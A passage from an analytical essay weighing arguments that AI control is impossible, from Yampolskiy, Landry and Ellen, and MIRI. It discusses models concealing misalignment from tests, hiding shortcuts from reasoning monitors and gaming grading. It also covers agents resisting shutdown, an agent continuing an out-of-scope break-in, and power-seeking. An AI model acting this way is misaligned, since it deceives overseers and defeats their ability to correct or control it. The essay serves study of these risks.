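Brcic and Yampolskiy add that several simplified explanations can usually fit the same decision. A dishonest system could therefore choose one that makes a harmful decision look harmless, and it could gain more from doing so the better it understood the person checking. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on AI systems to explain themselves.

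Yampolskiy reasons that if controlling AI requires solving an unsolvable problem, then control is impossible. The logic is valid, but he has to show that control requires solving each of the unsolvable problems he cites. For example, he cites a theorem that a classifier usually cannot satisfy three reasonable standards of fairness at once. This matters to a bank deciding who gets a loan, but has no obvious bearing on whether engineers can switch off a machine. Control also may not require a complete explanation of how an AI works, just as passengers trust pilots without a complete account of what happens in a pilot's brain.

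Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is more cautious than the 2022 paper. They list the limits on explanation as unproven, and say that claims that an AI cannot be switched off hold only under limited assumptions. They also find that some impossibility theorems are too specific or depend on hidden assumptions. They conclude that the limits on logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

Many partial limits could still make control unlikely. Suppose five safeguards each have an independent 80% chance of working. If safety requires all five, the chance of success is only 33%. If any one is enough, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. Yampolskiy's argument fits the first case, while engineers try to build systems like the second. However, a superintelligence might defeat several safeguards with the same trick, so their failures might not be independent.

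He also tries to show that Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs, will apply in practice. He accepts that engineers could avoid the theorem by designing a particular AI to be safe, but doubts that they will. As evidence, he compares attendance at a large machine-learning conference, about 10,000 people, with attendance at its safety workshop, about 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, there is a 91% chance that someone else will build the first general AI. Workshop attendance is a poor measure of how companies design their products. More importantly, a system that nobody designed for safety is still one particular program, not an arbitrary one.

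### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in solving it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who says control is possible, and ideally wants them to show how to achieve it.

This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who wants to switch on a dangerous machine, and nuclear regulators demand something similar. But a company's failure to prove that its system is safe does not show that a safe system is impossible. Yampolskiy claims that a safe design for superintelligence "doesn't exist". That claim covers every design anyone could ever invent, so it needs its own proof. He quotes Yudkowsky's point that a single counterexample would refute such a claim. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who says that early failures to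 solve a problem are weak evidence that it is hard.

According to Yampolskiy, the only way to disprove his findings definitively is to prove mathematically that AI safety is possible. Critics can reopen the question just by finding a gap in his argument, but even then, someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence would still have good reason to wait.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

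*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that people cannot exactly and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions. Someone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy allows that people could still make useful statistical forecasts.

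Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give prediction a larger role in their essay *Pessimism about AI safety*. They argue that people can know a system is aligned only if they know whether its behaviour will lead to outcomes they want, such as human survival. Alignment therefore depends on prediction, which greater intelligence may make impossible.

The outcome of a system's actions can be predictable even when the individual actions are not. A weak chess player cannot predict the moves of a strong engine, but can be almost certain of losing to it. As the engine improves, its moves become harder to predict and the player's loss becomes more certain. Yampolskiy himself notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win.

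Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate this objection. People can predict that the Go program AlphaGo will win because they know its goal, but they may not know the goal of an advanced AI. If a system's goal is just a summary of how it behaves, as when people say that rabbits like carrots, knowing the goal requires predicting the behaviour. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to favour red floors, and start painting everything red once it had paint. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they regard this as a fantasy with current methods.

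*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter restatement, adds that people can learn a chess program's goal by running it, but that doing the same with a superintelligence is too dangerous. Nobody minds if a chess engine sacrifices its queen to win, but an AI acting in the world might sacrifice something that people value. The chess example thus refutes the claim that unpredictable actions make results unpredictable, but it does not show that people can find out a superintelligence's goal, which is again the problem of specifying and learning goals.

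The longer essay also tries to prove that certain prediction is impossible:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation, because it has to weigh the reasons first.
2. If a fairly simple method could predict whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself.
3. It would then know the result before deliberating, so no such method can exist.

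But a system can predict something about its decision without predicting the decision itself. A chess program that considers only legal moves can predict with certainty that its move will be legal before it has worked out which move to make. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument leaves probabilistic prediction open. People often predict their own choices with confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when the stakes are this high, the error in a forecast must provably stay within a set limit, and they know of no reliable way to ensure this.

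Kuhn's restatement leaves this argument out and relies on the halting problem instead. Kuhn concedes that the halting problem rules out only a general method of prediction, but argues that AI researchers must show their own systems are predictable. One commenter replied that most alignment researchers had given up on guarantees long ago. Kuhn answered that people should still become more pessimistic once they realise that alignment requires prediction.

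### From moratoriums to a permanent ban

In 2022 Yampolskiy recommended considering limited moratoriums and partial bans. He also suggested building collections of powerful but narrow AI systems, which would be easier to control individually. He told researchers not to give up, because they could make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts".

By September 2026, Yampolskiy wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause is not enough. Unlike the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he believes that no solution exists, so his argument for making the ban permanent depends on his claim that control is impossible.

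Yampolskiy would keep tools built for a single job, such as a program that predicts how proteins fold, and use them to cure diseases. This fits poorly with his 2022 claim that "restricted intelligence cannot outperform", because a narrow program can outperform people at its own task. He also suggested that these narrow systems might together act as a general AI, in which case the problem of control could return.

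Yampolskiy estimates that AI is more than 99% likely to cause human extinction. He told the podcast's host that he gives this figure because he believes nobody can build a controlled superintelligence, much as someone might give zero odds to a perpetual motion machine. The danger he describes depends on people building a superintelligence.

He therefore argues against accepting the risks as inevitable. "Not doing things is very easy", he said, though he recognised that a company that stops alone will lose its place to competitors. He wants the United States and China to press the leading laboratories to stop together, and argues that rulers who want to keep their power have a selfish reason to do so. He expects AI systems to begin improving themselves in about 2027. He urges people with no influence over the technology to vote for someone who might have it.

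## The argument that self-sustaining machines would drift towards their own needs

Yampolskiy doubts that people could control a superintelligence, while Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, doubt that it could control itself. They argue that even an AI with good aims and no rivals would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. They call this substrate-needs convergence. A system's substrate is the physical material it runs on, mostly silicon and metal for a computer.

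The argument applies only to machinery that could survive without people, which Ellen's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* calls fully autonomous AI. Such a system would keep learning and would run the mines, refineries, factories and power plants that supply its spare parts. No existing AI system can do this. According to the argument, people might build an aligned system of this kind, but it would not stay aligned.

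### Four premises and a conclusion

Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, gives a short version of the argument. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped to edit, sets it out in nine steps. The two versions share four main premises:

1. *Variation*: self-sustaining machinery keeps changing, because it learns new code and has to replace parts that wear out.
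2. *Selection*: some of these changes have effects that help the changed code or parts to last or multiply, so they become more common.
3. *Incompatibility*: artificial parts and living things need different conditions.
4. *Limited control*: no control system inside the machinery can detect and correct enough of the harmful effects to stop the process.

The conclusion is that the machinery gradually changes its surroundings to suit itself, until people can no longer survive there.

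*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of a dialogue by Landry, points out that carbon-based life needs oxygen and water, while machines are better off without the rust that oxygen causes. Suppose an AI runs thousands of factories, and the software in one of them happens to lower the oxygen level indoors. Its equipment corrodes more slowly, so it produces more parts, and those parts carry copies of its software to new factories. Some copies remove more oxygen, and these spread even faster. After enough rounds, the factories might be removing oxygen from the air outside, although no part of the system planned to.

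### Why good aims would not help

Many warnings about AI rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal will seek resources and protect itself because both help it reach the goal. That danger comes from planning, so giving the system the right goal might prevent it. Landry and Ellen argue instead that the danger comes from selection, which does not require planning.

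Ellen compares this to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite infects the cat. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite, but this doesn't protect it, because the parasite changes the rat's behaviour from within. Ellen adds that safeguards for people would burden the machinery, so parts that lost those safeguards would have an advantage.

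*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, applies natural selection to many AI agents competing in the world. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen calls that argument roughly right and extends it to a single AI with no competitors. Even one system has many parts and pieces of code spread across its infrastructure, and selection can act on those.

### Copying errors and learned errors

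The obvious objection to the first premise is that computers copy data almost perfectly. Anders Sandberg, who has discussed the argument with Landry, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that error-prone processes can be combined into a far more reliable one if their error rate is below a certain threshold.

A simple case is a majority vote among three copies. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p whenever p is below a half. Grouping the votes in threes and voting again reduces the error further. The table assumes that p is 1%, copies fail independently, the voting itself is reliable, and the system repairs all copies after each check.

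| Copies | Chance of a wrong result | Average time until one, at one check a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | about an hour |
| 9 | 1 in 3.8 million | about 6 weeks |
| 27 | 1 in 4.7 trillion | about 150,000 years |

With 81 copies, the average time would be far longer than the remaining life of the sun. Random copying errors are therefore not enough to support the argument, even over very long periods.

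Ellen accepts this, but the variation he has in mind comes from learning, which changes code on purpose. A flipped bit is an error because it differs from a stored original, but newly learned code has no original to compare it with. Voting doesn't help either if all 27 copies have learned the same mistake. This reply successfully defends the first premise, since a system that learns and rebuilds itself will certainly vary, but it doesn't show that the variation must affect the system's goals.

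One reader of *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* suggested keeping the goals in an unchanging core, protected by redundancy, and letting only the machines it directs adapt. Ellen's essay argues that such a controller would have to be a fully autonomous AI itself, so it would need its own controller, in an endless chain. But this chain, like Gumbau Mezquita's regress of supervisors, can end in a small, verified program. That program could preserve the system's stated goals for as long as its hardware was kept in repair. It could not guarantee that the system's actions had no harmful side effects, because nobody has written a definition of harm to check actions against. Landry and Ellen's argument is therefore stronger about side effects than about changing goals.

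### Who controls reproduction

Selection does not always produce selfishness. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders control reproduction and select for docility. They argue that there is less reason to expect selfish traits the more that intelligent agents direct selection. Boudry's 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, describes a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing on their own could be a grave danger.

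No human breeds the machinery Landry and Ellen describe, but a central AI could choose which of its own parts get copied, as a breeder would. Chips do not copy themselves, so a new design spreads only if factories build more of it, and the AI could restrict factories to designs it has tested. In the oxygen example, the AI could refuse to install the first factory's software anywhere else.

Ellen replies that error correction removes only the harmful variants it can detect, so undetectable ones can spread. This happens in nature, where bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Quillette notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. However, a variant that escapes detection must also do enough damage to matter, and large-scale damage is usually easier to detect.

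Petillo compares the problem to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but a few escape and kill the host. He leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse than an immune system, because he set out only to show that the argument is plausible. A reader of his essay proposed a hundred layers of defence, each able to report faults in the others, so that selection would have to defeat all of them at once. The layers would help much less if they all shared an undetected flaw.

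The same reader pointed out that people are having fewer children although evolution favours those who have more, so intelligent beings can evidently act against selection for a while. But another reader, commenting on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, expected cultures devoted to reproduction to dominate human society within a few thousand generations. That reader still thought a superintelligence could keep resisting selection, because it would be much better at predicting outcomes and minimising errors.

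### Separate environments

Machines and people need different conditions, but that doesn't have to lead to conflict. Melting silicon requires a temperature of about 1,400°C, but only inside the furnace, and a factory that needs oxygen-free air can keep that air indoors.

Landry accepts that a barrier could separate the two environments, but argues that it would have to remain perfect forever. In Yen's summary, even a momentary gap could let through machines that would multiply until they had consumed the living world. This again relies on the fourth premise, because it assumes that nobody could stop the first machines to get through.

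Yen also argues that the machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier. People trade physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and a self-sufficient AI would need none of these from them. One reader, Linda, objected that this restates the alignment problem, since an AI that cared about people would protect them without needing anything in return. Landry replied that alignment depends on a common metabolism, meaning similar needs for energy and materials, and that systems with different metabolisms must diverge over time. But two identical computers need the same electricity and cooling and can still run programs with opposite goals, so shared needs are not enough for shared goals. Landry's reply also does not prove that different needs rule out shared goals.

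Building the machines from a different material would not fully answer the worry. Yen grants that carbon-based hardware would be less toxic to people, but notes that chimpanzees lost out to humans despite having very similar bodies. The premise is therefore more about competition for space, energy and matter than about chemistry.

### The missing proof about control

Petillo states the fourth premise in its strongest form, which is that an AI would need more control to preserve its goals than is available to any system of any type. Commenters on both sides agreed that the argument depends mainly on this premise.

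The argument starts from the limits of prediction. Sensors miss things, and every model of the world leaves something out. In some systems the resulting errors cancel, as when the random movements of gas molecules average out to a steady pressure. In others they grow. Petillo's example is the three-body problem, in which a tiny error in the positions of three orbiting objects eventually ruins any forecast of their paths. He suggests that an AI acting on the whole world would face a system in which errors grow. A larger AI could model more, but it would also have more parts, and the possible interactions between them would multiply faster than its ability to monitor them.

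But an AI can control something without forecasting it far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits near a point where the combined pull of the Sun and Earth makes small errors grow, and engineers keep it in place with a small engine burn every few weeks. They can do this without knowing its path a century from now, as long as they know what to measure and make each correction in time.

Defenders of the argument reply that nobody knows in advance what to measure. In the discussion of Petillo's essay, one of them cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. Several small oversights had combined in a way that no inspection caught. The case shows that control can fail even when people try hard, but not that failures must accumulate until the whole system is lost. Another commenter noted that engineers run many complicated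 systems with very low failure rates.

Also, people need only some conditions to stay within limits, such as temperature, oxygen and the amount of poison in food and water. In the summary, Yen considers whether an AI could simply monitor these, and mainly answers that it would have no economic reason to protect people. This changes the claim from what an AI *could* not do to what it *would* not do, which good aims could affect.

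Landry and Ellen maintain that the argument is provable, but the essays argue for the fourth premise without proving it. Yen cites Rice's theorem, which is proved but leaves open whether one particular system can be controlled well enough. Petillo treats the proof as outside his essay's scope, and told a reader that it involves mathematics he does not understand. When another reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen asked whether people would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar analytical language, and said they first had to understand the argument's overall shape. The other premises are partly claims about how real machines would behave, so they need evidence as well as logic. A critic of Ellen's *The Control Problem* said the argument described a plausible scenario, but that Ellen had not shown it to be inevitable.

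### Five hundred years, or longer than the sun will last

An event with a constant yearly risk of one in a million is almost certain to happen given unlimited time, but has only a 0.01% chance of happening within a century. A reader of *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* commented that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, and that leaving out the timescale would be misleading.

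Petillo says that the argument does not assume infinite time. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years. He gives three reasons: factories could reproduce hardware in days or months, code can cross the planet in seconds, and selection could reuse functions that already exist. These are good reasons to expect machines to change faster than animals. But fast communication would also help the AI find and remove harmful variants, so the speed of change alone doesn't determine whether the AI could stop the drift.

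Oxygen again shows how much depends on the rate. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Machines that removed 100 billion tonnes a year would take 1,200 years to remove a tenth of it. If they removed 3% more each year, it would take only about 120 years. Either way, anyone with a simple instrument could measure the decline long before it became deadly.

One reader who found Ellen's account clear and persuasive still expected the effect to be too weak to measure before the sun explodes. Ellen answered that organic evolution took 3.4 billion years to produce a species able to destroy itself, and that artificial evolution would be much faster. He treated that figure as an upper limit, but organic evolution had no superintelligence working against it. He also admitted that calculating the actual rate was "above my paygrade". Without that calculation, the argument gives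 no reason to think the drift would take 500 years rather than 500 million.

### What they conclude about building such machines

Several readers pointed out that an aligned superintelligence could discover the problem itself and then shut down, move its industry to another planet, or leave some essential jobs to people so that it never became self-sufficient. Ellen objects that this assumes an AI can stay aligned long enough to act. Petillo warns that in a system already spread across the world, a shutdown might favour the parts that were hardest to switch off. Petillo also replies that if one AI deliberately stayed dependent on people, somebody else would build one without that limit, but this argument relies on competition between developers rather than selection among a machine's parts.

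*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) supports a more conditional version of the argument. In its model, selection can eventually eliminate alignment once AI systems can sustain their growth without human help. Even if some alignment survives, it may not be enough to prevent human decline. But people still influence which systems receive money, get used and multiply, and they can make alignment an advantage by restricting systems that seem to pursue their own ends.

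*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it. Landry and Ellen therefore do not ask people to accept the danger. People could still keep AI that depends on them for power, parts and repairs, since the argument applies only to machinery that can do without people.

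## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case that alignment will fail in practice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that people could align a superintelligence if they had enough time and the chance to recover from failed attempts, but it expects them to have neither. Its argument is the best-known version of the claim that alignment is impossible in practice. MIRI places the danger at the moment when an AI first becomes able to overpower people, so its argument doesn't rely on undecidability or on machines drifting over centuries.

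### The missing textbook

In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) lists many reasons to expect disaster, but first writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the present situation to the early history of neural networks. For decades most researchers used sigmoid units, which squash every number into a narrow range and work badly in networks with many layers. ReLU units, which are simpler and work much better, became popular only later. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to rely on methods as fragile as the sigmoid.

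Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks present methods would miss even this target. He doesn't require a proof of safety or exact agreement with human values, so the limits on certification hardly affect his argument. Yampolskiy, by contrast, rejects any system that lacks a permanent guarantee.

He argues that time is short because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to build one too. In his view, a careful developer therefore gains little by building only weak, safe systems, because they wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

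Yudkowsky concludes that the first developers would have to use their AI for a "pivotal act" drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example is destroying all the world's graphics chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be. An AI that powerful would already be dangerous if misaligned.

This part of the argument depends more on politics than on computer science. If governments could agree to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, nobody would need an AI to do it, and developers could stay with weak systems for as long as alignment research took. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that restraint by every powerful actor would only delay the disaster unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. MIRI now campaigns for something close to that worldwide halt.

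### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, two months before the list appeared, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, and MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but his pessimism was sincere. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to die with slightly more dignity.

But the post defines dignity as whatever improves humanity's odds of survival, and measures it in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one bit, and so is raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless therefore still has a reason to prefer one project to another.

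Yudkowsky advises people to keep working while being honest about the odds. He warns against betting everything on a comforting assumption, for example that a favourite scheme must work because everyone is doomed otherwise. Such an assumption is probably false, he argues, and people who make one tend to make more. He also warns against lying to keep others calm or acting unethically out of desperation. His reason is that an unexpected opportunity might still appear, and people could use it only if they had kept their judgement and the trust of others.

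*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies that even if doom is very likely, Yudkowsky's framing is depressing and will make some people less effective. ("Outs" are the cards that could still save a losing hand.) Its aim is still the same as his, to raise the odds of survival.

In the post, Yudkowsky called survival unattainable and said he was trying a little less hard than before. But the post's scale for measuring how much each project reduces the risk would be of little use to someone who believed that nothing could reduce it. MIRI also kept working on the problem, announcing in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably become a higher priority than its own research.

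### Goals that nobody chose

Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's current argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out a month later. The argument has five steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the game of Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.
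2. A system that can complete long and difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently.
3. Present training methods cannot determine which goals those are.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would take resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it.
5. Developers cannot learn from this failure, because nobody would survive it.

Without an aggressive response from governments, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90%.

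Bensinger and colleagues illustrate the second step with the chess program Stockfish, which never stops trying to win but changes its tactics as soon as an opponent blocks them. An AI that pursued a real-world goal this way would treat people as obstacles if they tried to switch it off or give it a new goal. It would not need a survival instinct to resist, since it could not reach its goal once it was off. Stockfish does nothing to protect its power supply, because its calculations cover only the chessboard, but an AI agent that runs errands, writes software and sends messages is not limited in this way. In 2022 Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to get itself shut down.

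The third step is central to the case. MIRI's researchers worry less about choosing the wrong training target, which is the problem with proxy objectives, than about a system not adopting the target at all. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares training to growing a plant with water, soil and sunlight, which a gardener can do without understanding the plant's DNA.

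Small experiments have produced such failures. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests. Soares gives a human example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat well. Once people could make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat badly. He expects the helpfulness of current AI systems to break down in a similar way.

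These examples show that training can produce a goal nobody chose, in a simple agent and in a general intelligence. They don't show how far the learned goal will usually be from the intended one. Bensinger and colleagues grant that modern training is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also notice that an agent hoards keys and retrain it in places with plenty of them, whereas nobody was checking and correcting the results of evolution. This works only if developers notice the failure while they can still correct it.

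### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky argues that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Developers can gather plenty of information from weaker systems, but those systems have no real opportunity to take over. Bensinger and colleagues compare testing such systems to checking whether people would abuse power by giving them power in a board game they know is being watched.

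MIRI's argument depends on a misaligned model concealing itself almost perfectly during testing. Suppose an aligned model passes every test. A misaligned model that always recognises a test will also pass every time, so even a million passes provide no evidence about which model the developers have. But if the misaligned model has a 1% chance of revealing its misalignment in each test, it has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 independent tests. Someone who started with even odds would then be more than 99% confident that a model that passed all 500 was aligned. The similarity of real tests makes near-perfect concealment more plausible, because a model that learned one reliable sign of a test could use it every time.

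AI models' early attempts at concealment were clumsy. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, rather badly, about when to lie so that it would be released. Bensinger and colleagues warn that people dismiss such behaviour because the first models to show it are bad at it. But clumsy deceivers are also the ones developers can catch and study. How much this helps depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts and whether remedies developed for these models also work on better liars.

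Yudkowsky expects the remedies to fail because he thinks some problems will first appear in dangerous systems, and others will return after developers have fixed them in weaker ones. He also expects a rapid gain in ability to break many safeguards at once. He again cites human evolution, in which contraception and much other technology arrived in a quick burst after tens of thousands of years of slow change.

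One commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* agreed that conditions in which mistakes are fatal differ from those in which they aren't, but questioned whether the difference matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Unlike an ordinary machine, an AI might notice that its situation had changed and act differently. However, an AI that had only been pretending to be helpful must already have had a goal to hide. The one-attempt problem explains why a hidden goal would be so dangerous, but the evidence that an AI will have one has to come from the third step of the argument.

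MIRI argues that heavily restricting a superintelligence would make it useless. Bensinger and colleagues accept that burying one deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, might keep it harmless, but they point out that people build AI to have large effects on the world and give it the access it needs. Many arrangements fall between total isolation and full access. For example, a system might be allowed to output only mathematical proofs, which a small program then checks. Yudkowsky would object that a superintelligence could manipulate people through any output they read, and that such limited use would not stop a rival from building an unrestricted one. The first objection is weaker if people see only the checker's verdict, but the system is then much less useful.

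### Many short steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says MIRI's core argument is much weaker than its proponents claim. It summarises the argument as follows. Developers will train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. The AI will then improve itself until it has much more intelligence and freedom than it had in training, and nobody can predict what it will do.

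On this account, the danger comes from the size of the jump between training and use. A reader of *The Problem* objected that its conclusions effectively depend on AI becoming superhuman very quickly. If progress is slower, developers can divide the jump into many short steps. They build a system slightly more capable than the last, check it with the help of earlier systems they already trust, and correct the flaws they find before going further, so nobody has to judge a system far more intelligent than all of its checkers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly assumes that general ability will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, which would let developers discover flaws in their methods as they go.

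Suppose the path to superintelligence takes 20 steps, and each new system has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If nobody checks, the chance of getting through all 20 steps safely is 12%. If checks catch nine out of ten failures and developers correct them, the chance rises to 82%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that short steps help very little without good checks, and that the checks must stay good as the systems improve.

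Bensinger and colleagues think plans to align a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI are unsound. They also argue that training on human ratings breaks down once people can't follow the solutions they are rating. OpenAI conceded this in July 2023, when it set up a team to align superintelligence and wrote that its existing techniques would not scale to it. It disbanded the team ten months later. MIRI's researchers think alignment could take several generations of scientists to solve.

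The objection to using unaligned helpers is strong if the first helper is already a capable deceiver, but weaker if it is too limited to do much harm. MIRI itself regards weak systems as safe to study. Yudkowsky's low target also supports gradual work, because small flaws can remain as long as none is fatal. Speed is the greater difficulty, because if AI systems take over AI research, developers may have only days at each step to run checks that need months.

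### What checks found in 2026

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this check can fail. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for earning a high score without doing the task properly accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

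Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, in which terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure was probably the cause.

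Yudkowsky predicted this in 2022, when he wrote that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. But the result is also an example of gradual work succeeding, because Google found the problem in a small run where it did no harm, and the remedy is simple. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

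They also report that Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google released, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. MIRI would expect even a dangerous model to behave well in such tests. Still, sabotage would have been evidence for MIRI's case, so its absence must be at least slight evidence against it. It can't be strong evidence, because MIRI's argument is about systems that could win a conflict with humanity.

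Another reason written reasoning is becoming less informative is that more capable models seem to do more of their thinking without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

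Interpretability researchers instead try to read a network's internal activity. Anthropic's team long hoped to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind.

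This is better than in 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside these networks. He added that discovering a model's plan to kill people would not tell anyone how to build a model without such a plan. Anthropic's team is now working on that problem too, by investigating what causes unwanted behaviour, which has included cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. If researchers can trace such behaviour to something in the training, developers can change the training and see whether the behaviour stops. But they would have to avoid training directly against the new monitors, or they might repeat what happened in Google's run.

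### From wrong goals to seizing power

Even a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not try to take over. MIRI expects it to because of instrumental convergence. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this moves too fast. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
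- Many would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he argues that the usual evidence supports only the weaker ones. He makes the same criticism of mathematical theorems about power-seeking. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is meant to show that for most goals an agent benefits from keeping its options open, which falls far short of disempowering humanity.

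Thorstad also points out that a misaligned AI need not be dangerous. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people would lose. He grants that training can produce wrong goals, but notes that many known examples, such as the key-collecting agent, involve very simple systems. Language models understand what people mean much better. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

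That answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, which MIRI does not dispute. Bensinger and colleagues note that an AI can pass an ethics test without sharing the values it describes. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difference, because one agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on. Thorstad's bank example has a related weakness. He has scruples because he has roughly ordinary human values, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would have anything similar.

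But MIRI has not established the third claim either. Bensinger and colleagues compare the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Like the measure-zero proof in *The Alignment Trap*, this comparison is little guide to what training tends to produce. The break-in also fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity. Thorstad's criticism makes a risk estimate above 90% hard to defend, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, particularly as a single system that sought total power might be enough to disempower humanity.

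### Evidence that would separate the two sides

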